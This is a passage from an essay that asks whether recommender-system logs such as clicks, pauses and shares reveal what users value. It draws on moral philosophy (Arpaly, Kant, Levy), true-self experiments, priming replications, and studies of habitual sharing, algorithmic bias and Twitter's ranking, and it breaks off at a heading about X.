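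According to Sripada, caring about something has four kinds of effect. It motivates a person to act for that thing's own sake. It makes them want to go on caring, so that at least part of them would object to taking a pill that erased the care. It disposes them to judge the thing good or worth pursuing, and it affects their emotions. He holds that an action can express a care even if the person does not approve of the action on reflection, so he can count spontaneous and weak-willed acts as expressions of the self.

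McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that even if Sripada is right about Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, his account implies that real people who are struggling to recover are responsible for their relapses. A relapse can serve something a person does care about, such as company or relief from grief, and so can scrolling. Someone who watches clips until two in the morning because the flat feels empty may be expressing how much they care about company. An engineer who concluded that they care about the clips would be right that the behaviour expresses a value but wrong about which one.

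Eric Schwitzgebel gives more weight than Arpaly does to what people say about themselves. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he imagines Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark than when other students do, and expects less of Black students in general. In his view, to have a belief or another attitude is to match, closely enough, a broad pattern of dispositions to act, feel, think and speak in certain ways, so Juliet's sincere judgement alone doesn't settle what she believes. She only partly matches the pattern for believing that all races are equally intelligent, so it is not quite right to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

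Applied to values, this means that sincerely saying you value something counts, but only as one part of the pattern. Someone might praise local shops and feel sad whenever one closes, but buy nearly everything from Amazon. Schwitzgebel could describe which parts of the pattern are present without answering yes or no to whether this person values local shops. Huck may be a similar case, because he protects Jim and apologises to him but would say, and think, that he ought to turn Jim in. A recommender's ranking can't express this kind of answer, because a middling score for local shops would also fit someone who is mildly fond of them in every respect.

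### What months of logs add to a single click

A single click is often like the donation of a woman Arpaly calls a capricious philanthropist. A charity phones on a Sunday morning, and she gives because she thinks "why not?" and her credit card is within reach of the bed. Her reason may be a good one, but the position of the card explains much of what she did. Similarly, a user may watch a video only because it was next and took no effort. A record covering several months can show what the user does when watching takes more effort.

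Two people might each watch a hundred videos about birds in half a year. The first watches whatever the feed plays, including football when the feed switches to it. The second searches for birds after the feed has stopped showing them, and sits through shaky footage of a distant heron. Their totals are the same, but only the second person's record contains Arpaly's motivational sign of concern, because only that person kept watching birds when it was inconvenient.

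A long record can also show which features of a video a person responds to. Take the woman who watches a Welsh-language crime serial to keep up her grandmother's language. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform offers her the following programmes over six months:

| | Offered | Finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime dramas in Welsh | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Other programmes in Welsh | 30 | 21 | 70% |
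| Crime dramas in other languages | 40 | 4 | 10% |

One evening with the serial could be explained equally well by an interest in crime or an interest in Welsh. The table is strong evidence for Welsh, so her conduct supports the description she would give of herself, even though nobody asked her for it. But that evidence exists only because the platform happened to offer her gardening programmes in Welsh and crime programmes in Danish. A system that had classed her as a crime fan in the first week might never have offered the gardening programmes.

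Responding to Welsh is still not quite the same as responding to a reason. She could be watching for her grandmother's sake, to pass an exam, or because she admires an actor who works mainly in Welsh television, and these reasons have different places in what Sripada calls the hierarchy of motives. Passing the exam would be a means to something else, like Katya's bus. If she stopped watching the day after an exam, that would be good evidence that she had been watching to pass it, but the platform would have to know the date. Logs therefore only partly meet the condition of sensitivity to reasons. We can use them to rule out some reasons, and they are more useful for this when the circumstances vary more.

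It is harder to tell from a log whether someone behaves consistently across different situations, because a platform usually observes one kind of situation many times. Arpaly describes a teacher, Steve, who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. She calls this "incomplete, defeasible evidence" of devotion to his students. If his attendance came from a blind work ethic that he would show just as well managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory, it would not be evidence of anything good about him. She adds that a fair-weather friend can last for many years in comfortable conditions. Watching a feed that plays by itself is comfortable too, so a three-year habit on one app may be weaker evidence of caring than three awkward trips to a library.

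People can also care deeply about something without having acted on it regularly. Arpaly allows that a teacher who was indifferent to his students could read a novel about teaching and quickly come to care about them as deeply as Steve does. Observers would be right to wait before judging how deep his concern is, but waiting only tests the concern and does not deepen it. She also warns that nobody can tell how much professors value friendship from how often they chat in the corridor, since the quiet ones may be facing a tenure decision and the talkative ones may be on leave. Similarly, someone who watches half as much political debate in March as in February may have a new baby and care about politics as much as before.

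Some emotional responses leave traces in a log, such as angry replies, crying-face reactions and repeated plays of a clip. These can be evidence that a person cares about something, but it may not be the video. On Arpaly's account, a person who replies furiously to a clip of someone kicking a dog shows concern for dogs. Many feelings leave no trace, because people often scroll on without reacting.

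A log is weakest as evidence of what people fail to notice. Smith can draw a conclusion from forgetting a birthday because she knew the date and had every opportunity to remember it. If a user who claims to care about refugees scrolls past forty appeals for them, the log doesn't show how many the user took in, or whether the user gives to a refugee charity every month by bank transfer.

### When people read their feed as evidence about themselves

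Ellie House, the journalist who realised she was bisexual, treated her Netflix and Spotify recommendations as a clue. If conduct can reveal what people care about before they know it, her viewing may have expressed an interest she had not yet recognised, rather as Huck's apology did.

But House saw what the platforms recommended, not the records of her own behaviour. To learn about themselves from a feed, people have to infer first what behaviour produced it, and then what that behaviour reveals. Brown uses the case of Hao, the married bisexual man whose feed is full of LGBTQ+ content, to show how the first inference can fail. Hao concludes that he behaves like other members of the community. But he may live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and the platform may be basing its recommendations on his location.

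Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Hao starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that he behaves online as he now suspects. If 90 per cent of people who behave that way have a feed like his, and only 10 per cent of those who don't, the feed should raise his estimate to about 79 per cent. In the Castro, perhaps 75 per cent of people who don't behave that way have such a feed too, so the same feed should raise his estimate only to about 34 per cent.

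A feed may also seem to target an identity that the system has no category for. Brown recalls that in 2018 some Black viewers reported that Netflix seemed to be choosing films for them by race. He describes this as an unintended effect of a system that searches for any pattern that predicts engagement. Those patterns may pick out groups that no one identifies with, such as people who have recently bought a novelty sweater. Researchers have found that users' own theories about why they see what they see are often wrong.

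Being mistaken would do Hao little harm, since he already knows that he is bisexual. It could do more harm to Farah, the progressive Muslim woman who concluded from her feed that she behaves like a conservative one. If the platform is choosing content based on her address, she is avoiding her relatives to overcome a part of herself that, as Brown remarks, may not exist. The conduct view does not support her conclusion either, because a feed is not conduct. How she treats her friends and what upsets her are better evidence. The conservative content annoyed her, and on Arpaly's account annoyance is a sign of what someone cares about.

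Given the same kind of evidence, Hao also thinks his supposed behaviour reveals who he is, whereas Farah thinks hers is something to correct. Psychologists have found a similar difference in how people judge others.

### Whose desires people call their own

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked which parts of a mind people assign to the "true self", the person someone really is deep down. In one study, some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to assign the man's belief to his true self only when it was accepting, and conservatives only when it was disapproving. Neither group, then, consistently identified the true self with reflection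 or with feeling.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, tested whether the same thing happens when people say what someone values. They gave 54 students one of two stories from an earlier study by Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one, a man called Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the other, loosely based on Huck, Jim believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both stories he wishes the pull would go away. Students rated whether Jim "actually values" what he is drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). They agreed more when he was drawn to equality (an average of 4.41) than when he was drawn to discrimination (6.63). They rated his feelings and beliefs similarly in the two stories,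 but were more willing to say that his true self was drawn to equality (4.07) than to discrimination (5.63). The true-self ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in the value ratings, although such an analysis can't establish by itself which judgement came first.

Another of their experiments concerned weakness of will, the fault Huck accuses himself of. In one version, an assassin decides to quit but kills again for the money. In the other, he decides to carry on but keeps feeling that killing is wrong and looks for peaceful work. He goes against his own decision in both. On a scale where 9 meant strong agreement, participants' agreement that he showed weakness of will was 5.73 when he killed and 2.74 when he looked for peaceful work.

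Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for the better or the worse, for instance by giving up or taking up heavy drinking, and rated from 1 to 9 how far the person was now being true to their deepest self. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23. The researchers also found the political pattern:

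| | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect of good and bad changes was smaller than in the original study, and the political effect was much larger. Participants still attributed some bad changes to the true self. When they had to choose between it and a "surface self" learned from society, they chose the true self more often in four of the eight bad cases and the surface self more often in only one. Lee and Feldman left out the study about the man in conflict with himself, which is the closest to Huck's situation. They also report that some participants found the sudden changes of character confusing.

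These results are some evidence against the endorsement view as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "values". Students were told that Jim rejected both pulls, yet many were willing to say that he valued equality. A philosopher can reply that ordinary judgements are biased here and that a good theory should correct them. Frankfurt and Watson would then need support for their view other than its fit with intuition.

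The results are at least as awkward for the conduct view, because its best-known example is Huck Finn, whose conduct readers admire. Perhaps they credit Huck with caring about Jim because they approve of what he does. A useful test is a viewer who sincerely believes in racial equality but keeps seeking out videos that mock immigrants, on several apps, and laughs at them. If conduct reveals values whether or not people endorse them, he partly values something he would be ashamed to admit. Arpaly accepts such conclusions, since she also thinks that people with good convictions can have racist gut reactions. Her remarks on Goebbels show that she doesn't treat every decent impulse as deep, either. Her theory treats admirable and shameful conduct more evenly than the intuitions that make it attractive, and anyone who applies it to a log of behaviour has to do the same.

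Engineers would find it difficult to separate users' values from their bad habits without drawing on their own moral and political views. If someone watches both charity appeals and angry political clips, one engineer might call the first the user's values and the second a bad habit, while a colleague with other politics might sort the clips differently. Asking the user would not remove the problem. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves at 83 out of 100 for moral goodness and 15 for badness, so people would probably be more willing to say that the charity appeals reflect who they are than that the angry clips do, even if they had sought out both equally often.

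## Whether nonconscious behaviour can express values

Engineers could avoid judging the content by counting only what users decided to do. They would disregard nonconscious behaviour, meaning behaviour that starts or continues without awareness or a decision, such as reflexive pauses and habitual scrolling. Under this rule, a charity appeal and an angry clip would count equally if the user had decided to watch both. Greene and Shmueli draw on Kant to suggest a moral reason for such a rule.

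### The Kantian argument

Kant called the principle on which a person acts a maxim. "I will keep my promises even when it costs me" is a maxim, and so is "I will borrow money and not repay it". He held that it is wrong to act on a maxim unless you could will that everyone act on it. Greene and Shmueli suggest that nonconscious behaviour lies "outside the realm of the moral" because it does not result from applying a universal maxim, so a Kantian might conclude that it does not represent anyone's moral identity. They put this tentatively and briefly, but the reasoning seems to be:

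1. A person's moral identity consists of what they do on maxims that they could will everyone to follow.
2. Nonconscious behaviour follows no maxim.
3. Much of the behaviour that recommenders log is nonconscious.
4. Much of that behaviour therefore does not represent the person's moral identity.

Premise 1 makes people's moral identity look too good. A man who carefully plans a fraud could not will everyone to act as he does, so the premise leaves the fraud out of his moral identity. Kant, by contrast, describes evil people in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* as having adopted evil maxims. The premise would be better if it said that moral identity consists of what people do on the maxims they have adopted, good or bad. The rest of the argument works just as well with this change.

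Premise 2 depends on whether people must be aware of their maxims. Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that even strenuous self-examination never fully reveals our hidden motives. The philosopher Onora O'Neill interprets maxims as underlying principles that guide many particular acts and that a person may be unable to state. A host who refills a guest's glass while absorbed in conversation could be acting on a maxim of hospitality. If O'Neill is right, much unreflective behaviour follows a maxim. The premise still holds for reflexes, such as when a flash of colour stops someone's thumb.

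Kant's hostility to habit gives Greene and Shmueli some support. He wrote in his *Anthropology* that habit deprives even good actions of their moral worth, because people repeat them mechanically. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he objects to practised good conduct only where it does not rest on considered and firm principles. If a shopkeeper gives the right change without thinking, Kant could allow that her habit is part of her virtue provided she resolved long ago to be honest and would correct a mistake as soon as she noticed it, but not if she has merely learned the movements. The argument therefore need not exclude every virtuous habit, but it does exclude those that never rested on a principle.

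Aristotle would count some unplanned behaviour as an expression of values. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he remarks that a person who stays calm in a sudden danger seems braver than one who stays calm in a danger they foresaw, because the sudden response owes more to character and less to preparation. Similarly, someone who stops scrolling without thinking when they see a stranger's plea for help may reveal more about themselves than someone who plans which appeals to be seen liking.

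Even if all its premises were true, the argument would show at most that nonconscious behaviour does not express a person's moral identity. Such behaviour could still be evidence of that identity. A blush, for example, can be good evidence that someone is ashamed, even though blushing is not acting on a maxim.

### Awareness, habit and skill

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues, without relying on Kant, that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. On the theory of consciousness he favours, conscious information is available to the whole mind, so people can check it against everything else they believe and care about. Unconscious information reaches only a few specialised processes. These processes may produce behaviour that conflicts with most of what the person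 cares about, so Levy denies that the behaviour expresses their outlook as a whole.

One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove about twenty kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, killed her mother and badly injured her father, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. Parks must have used considerable skill to drive there, but he could not weigh what he was doing against his affection for the victims.

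Levy's condition excludes less behaviour than Greene and Shmueli's argument does. He does not require a decision before every movement, or awareness of each one. People who scroll out of habit usually know what they are looking at, so an hour of habitual scrolling could meet his condition. The condition would exclude a pause that began before the user had registered the video, and a tendency to linger on posts by people of one's own race if the user was unaware of it.

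George Sher had defended a more inclusive view in *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness* (2009). In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. Sher thinks she can be responsible because the lapse arises from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. Levy could answer that her love of the dog is one of those attitudes, and that it had no chance to affect what she did.

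Skilled responses are harder to dismiss as expressions of value. An experienced nurse may see a patient turn grey and lower the bed before she has put into words what is wrong. Her years of practice don't make the act any less hers. Bill Pollard argues that a habitual action belongs to a person partly because the person can intervene and stop it. Nancy Snow argues that habitual virtuous actions are done for reasons, since they serve the person's goals even when those goals are not in mind at the time.

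Psychologists often use "habit" differently. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) describes habits as learned associations between a cue and a response, where people perform the response with little sensitivity to the outcome. The nurse's response is very sensitive to the outcome, because she would stop if she saw that the grey colour came from the lighting. Someone who opens an app whenever they are in a lift, even when they know there is no signal, has a habit in the psychologists' sense. Both act without deliberating, but only the nurse's behaviour depends on whether it serves something she cares about. This difference seems more relevant to whether a habit expresses a value than the absence of a decision does.

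### The evidence from goal priming

Greene and Shmueli support premise 3 partly with research on goal priming. In these experiments, researchers expose people to words or images connected with a goal, then look for signs that they are pursuing it without realising. Greene and Shmueli quote a claim that primed people persist at a task and resume it after an interruption, much as people with conscious goals do.

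They also cite a well-known 2001 study in which John Bargh and colleagues reported that people performed better on a demanding task after seeing words such as "strive" and "attain". Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) tried twice to repeat this result. Their first experiment, with 98 people, found no effect, and the averages went in the opposite direction. Their second followed up on Bargh's finding that a five-minute delay made the effect stronger, and it also failed to repeat the result. FORRT's *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failure to repeat another study of this kind.

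Reviews of the wider field of social priming disagree. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 351 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which remained stable when they adjusted for publication bias. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked only at attempts to repeat earlier studies as closely as possible:

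| | Replications | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one original author took part | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The independent replications deserve more weight. If researchers mostly publish successes, a meta-analysis starts from a biased set of studies, and no statistical correction can reliably remove the bias. Defenders of priming reply that the effects are very sensitive to context, so other teams may miss some condition that matters. But if the effects need such special conditions, we could infer little from them about what happens when someone glances at a phone on a bus.

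The Kantian argument does not depend on goal priming. Premise 3 requires only that people often pause, scroll and open apps without deciding to, which is plausible from everyday experience and research on habit. Goal priming would have counted against premise 2, because persistently pursuing a goal without being aware of it would look much more like acting on a principle than like a reflex. The failed replications are a bigger problem for Snow's account of virtuous habit, which draws on goal-priming research.

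Greene and Shmueli's other evidence is also in tension with their conclusion. It concerns ideomotor actions, which are movements people make without feeling in control of them. In a study they cite, Hélène Gauchou and colleagues (2012) had people answer yes-or-no questions both aloud and with a Ouija board. When people thought they were guessing, they were right 50 per cent of the time aloud and 65 per cent with the board. If this result is sound, a movement can express knowledge that the person does not realise they have. Showing that movements cannot express values in the same way would then require a separate argument.

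### How much decision a signal contains

Logged signals differ greatly in how much decision they usually contain. This table gives a rough grading:

| Signal | Usual degree of decision | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor movement | Almost none | Someone points at each line as they read it |
| Pause | Little | Someone stops in order to watch |
| Autoplay continuation | None needed | Someone leaves it running because they want the next episode |
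| Habitual opening of an app | Little | Someone opens it to check on a sick friend |
| Click | Some, often brief | Someone taps by accident |
| Search | Considerable, since the user has to say what they want | Someone accepts a suggested search |
| Follow | Considerable, since it affects later feeds | Someone accepts a whole list of suggested accounts |
| Purchase | Usually the most, since it costs money | A subscription renews itself |

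Clicks are especially hard to classify as conscious or nonconscious. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that people can click mindlessly, and argue that algorithms should infer mental states and not just predict behaviour. Under European data protection guidance, which Greene and Shmueli quote, scrolling or swiping can never count as consent to data processing, because it is hard to distinguish from other activity. It is reasonable to set a higher standard for consent than for evidence of interest, but the same difficulty arises when a platform treats scrolling as a sign of what someone wants.

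People who hold the four views of value would use this grading differently. Someone who thinks that choice reveals preference would accept a search, a follow or a purchase as evidence of preference if the user knew the options. A strict behaviourist would have trouble excluding even cursor movements, because on that theory it doesn't matter how a selection came about.

On the endorsement view, no signal is enough by itself to show what someone values, because people can regret a purchase as much as a pause. But people can also endorse a habit. Someone who has trained themselves to open a language app every morning may do it half asleep and still be acting on a policy they endorse. Those who hold that people must be able to claim their values as their own could also accept this habit, if the person can explain what it is for. They would usually reject a reflexive pause, because the user was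 not doing anything they could describe as their own action.

On the conduct view, more nonconscious behaviour can express values. A bird-lover notices birds without deciding to, and Nomy Arpaly treats what people notice as a sign of what they care about. If a user consistently pauses at herons but not at equally colourful cartoon parrots, the pauses may express care about birds, whereas a pause that any bright object would have caused does not.

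Recommender systems are likely to rely heavily on users' least deliberate behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast, emotional responses are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more consistent across users. Engineers who train a system to predict accurately will therefore favour these responses without intending to.

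### Sharing news out of habit

Ceylan and colleagues tested whether habit makes people less sensitive to what they share. In four studies with 2,476 participants in total, Facebook users saw headlines laid out as Facebook posts and chose whether to share each one. The researchers measured habit by asking how far participants agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking".

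One study used eight true and eight false headlines, and another used accurate headlines that leaned left or right. The researchers reported these rates of sharing:

| | Strong habits | Weak habits |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 43% | 15% |
| False headlines | 38% | 6% |
| Headlines that fitted the person's politics | 45% | 21% |
| Headlines that went against them | 16% | 3% |

They concluded that habitual sharers respond automatically to cues on the platform, with little regard for accuracy or their own political beliefs. If so, these users' shares would be weak evidence of what they value, even though sharing takes more effort than pausing.

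The evidence is less secure than these figures suggest. Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 re-analysis, found that the percentages were predictions from a statistical model. The people with "weak habits" were hypothetical, because their habit scores would have been below the scale's minimum. The report also criticises the researchers' measure of discernment, the tendency to share true headlines and not false ones. They compared the odds of sharing each, which can make people who share little look more discerning. Suppose one person shares two of eight true headlines and one of eight false ones, and another shares five true and four false. Each makes nine good decisions out of sixteen, counting true headlines shared and false ones not shared. But the first person's odds of sharing a true headline are 2.33 times their odds of sharing a false one, while the second person's are only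 1.67 times.

Transparent Replications closely examined one study by Ceylan and colleagues, in which some of the 839 participants judged the accuracy of headlines before deciding which to share. The reviewers reanalysed the results using the percentage of decisions that were good, which was only 3.6 points lower among the strongest habitual sharers than among the weakest. Ceylan and colleagues had also omitted quality checks on participants recruited online, and inattentive people answering at random would have looked like undiscerning habitual sharers. They reject most of the criticisms and reply that they have obtained similar results many times, including in later work with attention checks.

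The political results are similarly ambiguous. Habitual sharers were less partisan when measured by odds, but the gap between their sharing of agreeable and disagreeable headlines was 29 percentage points, compared with 18 for people with weak habits. Their sharing was clearly still sensitive to their politics, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it all as automatic.

The fourth study, in which the re-analysis found fewer problems, gives better evidence that behaviour can change without a change in values. In 80 practice trials, some participants earned points for sharing true headlines and holding back false ones, and others earned points for the reverse. In 16 further trials without rewards, the first group shared 66 per cent of true headlines and 24 per cent of false ones, compared with 54 and 33 per cent in the second. Yet both groups rated the importance of sharing accurate information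 almost identically, at 6.64 and 6.58 out of 7. An engineer who inferred from these choices that the second group cared less about accuracy would have mistaken the effect of the points for a difference in values. The training may not have worked through habit, though. Participants may instead have learned from the feedback to pay more attention to accuracy, or to recognise false stories.

### Training algorithms on quick choices

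Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied what happens when an algorithm learns from hurried behaviour. They asked people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty, while others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers trained one algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones, then had both rank films for the same users.

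| | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone from one's own group | Extra places the algorithm gave such films |
|---|---|---|
| 981 people, unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 |
| 981 people, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
| 753 white men, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 |
| 753 white men, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, people favoured their own group more when rushed, and the algorithm trained on their choices did too. In the second, neither group of participants showed a statistically significant preference, but both algorithms did. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out random variation across many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. Averaging does not explain why the rushed choices, which had the smaller measured bias, produced the more biased ranking. The second experiment therefore only partly supports their theory.

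They also audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported deliberating more about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with. The researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 people, who rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. They found no detectable bias in friend suggestions for 436 users. In India, they compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 participants. The gap in News Feed was 1.11 places, and they again found no clear bias in friend suggestions.

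This pattern fits the idea that automatic behaviour makes algorithms more biased, but the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. The preference measures also differed, since participants said how much they wanted to see posts but how familiar suggested friends were.

For convenience, Agan and colleagues call people's slower decisions their "preferences", but they acknowledge that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. Their experiments do not address the philosophical question of whether the bias in faster decisions also belongs to the person. Levy would deny that the bias expresses the outlook of someone unaware of it, while a defender of the conduct view might see it as part of what that person cares about. In either case, the algorithm pools users' data, so it may pass the bias on to users who do not share it.

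### Giving nonconscious behaviour less weight

Greene and Shmueli suggest that if nonconscious behaviour is regular enough for a model to detect, engineers could use the model to give that behaviour less weight. But they say it can be impossible to tell from observation alone whether a movement was a conscious action. A model can find a regular pattern in cursor movements without establishing whether the user was aware of them. Engineers would need other evidence to train it to make that distinction. For example, they could ask users just after a video whether they had meant to watch it.

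A company could also use such a model for the opposite purpose. Greene and Shmueli describe a patent for software that tracks people's nonconscious behaviour, including mouse movements, and adapts a web page to capture more of their attention.

Agan and colleagues propose a correction that does not require classifying each action. Engineers would estimate the bias from the difference between two signals, one more automatic than the other. In a simplified example with invented figures, a user's interest in posts by friends of another race scores 40 when measured by hovering and 46 when measured by comments. If automatic bias lowers the hovering score three times as much as the comment score, it has taken 9 points from the hovering score and 3 from the comment score, and the corrected score is 49. If it lowers the hovering score only twice as much, the corrected score is 52. The result depends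 heavily on this ratio, which engineers would have to estimate. Surveys can help them rank behaviours by how automatic they feel, but do not measure how much bias each contains.

The correction also assumes that bias is the only reason the two signals differ. Comments can also mislead, as X found with angry replies. And some automatic behaviour should count as evidence of what people value. If engineers discounted every quick response, they would discount the bird-lover's pauses at herons along with the pauses that any bright object would cause.

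## How far engagement departs from considered judgment

Engineers have reason to discount quick responses only if those responses lead people away from their considered preferences. If engagement mostly matches those preferences, a platform can keep learning from clicks and viewing time and do little harm. How often engagement and considered preferences differ is an empirical question, but it helps to know first what a mismatch would look like in a log of user behaviour.

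### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. Refilling the bowl may please the guest, or it may make things worse if the guest hoped the bowl would disappear. If the guest had been eating salad, a refill would probably be safe. A platform that relies on engagement is like a host who knows only how much the guests eat.

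In their model, the platform's engineers care only about benefiting users, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong. But the engineers observe only how many items a user gets through in a session. The user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears, and if an item hooks it, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing roughly how a visit tends to go. The model has four quantities:

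- v is the average benefit the reflective self gets from an item while it still wants to be there.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session starts with the items the reflective self wants. It wants the first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of these items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), or five if q is 0.8. Each brings a benefit of v and takes up time worth W, so their expected net value is (v − W)/(1 − q).

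Once the reflective self has had enough, the user can leave unless the last item hooked the impulsive self. The user therefore sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). The reflective self gets nothing from these items, and each still costs W. For the whole session:

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

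If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self stays away from the platform, and both length and benefit are zero.

Here are some illustrative figures, with W at 1 and v at 1.5:

| Feed | p | q | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |
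| As moreish as the user will put up with | 5/7 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 0 |

Engineers who tested the moreish feed and the more interesting feed would see the same rise in session length, from five items to six. But the moreish feed reduces users' benefit by two fifths, while the more interesting feed increases it by a fifth. If the engineers kept raising p, sessions would keep getting longer until p reached 5/7, beyond which users would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the particular numbers, when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The model therefore explains why someone might delete an app just when they are using it most.

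Moreish items can also be better, as when a funny video is both hard to stop watching and worth watching. Suppose v rises along with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from five items to six and increases the benefit from 2.5 to 3.5. If p rises further, sessions continue to lengthen but the benefit falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86 and sessions last almost eleven items. Engineers who took the early gains as proof that engagement tracks benefit would later reduce the benefit by continuing to raise p.

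Engagement can also mislead when the user has no inner conflict. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch ten short videos because the maker has spread a simple repair over a series. With p at 0, q at 0.9 and v at 1.2, the session lasts ten items and the benefit is 2, less than the 2.5 that five better videos would have brought. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for users than another available feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or hold users' interest for longer with less valuable items. They also show that if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, the feed with the longest sessions gives users nearly as much benefit as they could get.

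Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the reflective self as the one that counts. They describe its preferences as the "actual" ones and the impulsive self's as getting in the way. Adrian Piper, who thinks that whichever motive causes an action expresses the self, would presumably count the impulsive self's enjoyment too. On that view, if each unwanted item were as enjoyable as anything else the user could have done with the time, raising p from 0 to 0.5 would not make the user worse off. The formulas work equally well on either assumption, so we can't use them to determine which self has the person's values.

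### What Twitter users wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, while an overlay hid the tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed.

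Participants then rated both sets of tweets in a random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards an opposing group, and how it made them feel about each side.

People may see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts. Both feeds reflect whom a user follows, so comparing the algorithm's feed with the chronological one let the researchers estimate what the algorithm added. This table gives the differences between the feeds, measured in standard deviations, which show how much ratings typically varied within the chronological feed. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

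| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards an opposing group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

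If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm seemed angrier than a random chronological one about 63 times in 100. Users would prefer to see the algorithm's tweet about 52 times in 100 overall, but only about 45 times in 100 when both tweets were political.

Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform when they had the algorithmic feed, which suggests that they preferred it. In their answers to the audit, users preferred the algorithm's tweets very slightly overall but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The audit therefore supports the claim that Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that its users wanted less than those they would have seen in the chronological feed, but not the broader claim that engagement algorithms show people things they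 don't want.

Other features of the study limit how far we can generalise even this. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The researchers also sampled only the top of each feed. And people often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm had partly shaped the chronological feed too, which may have made the differences smaller.

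### How X ranks posts now

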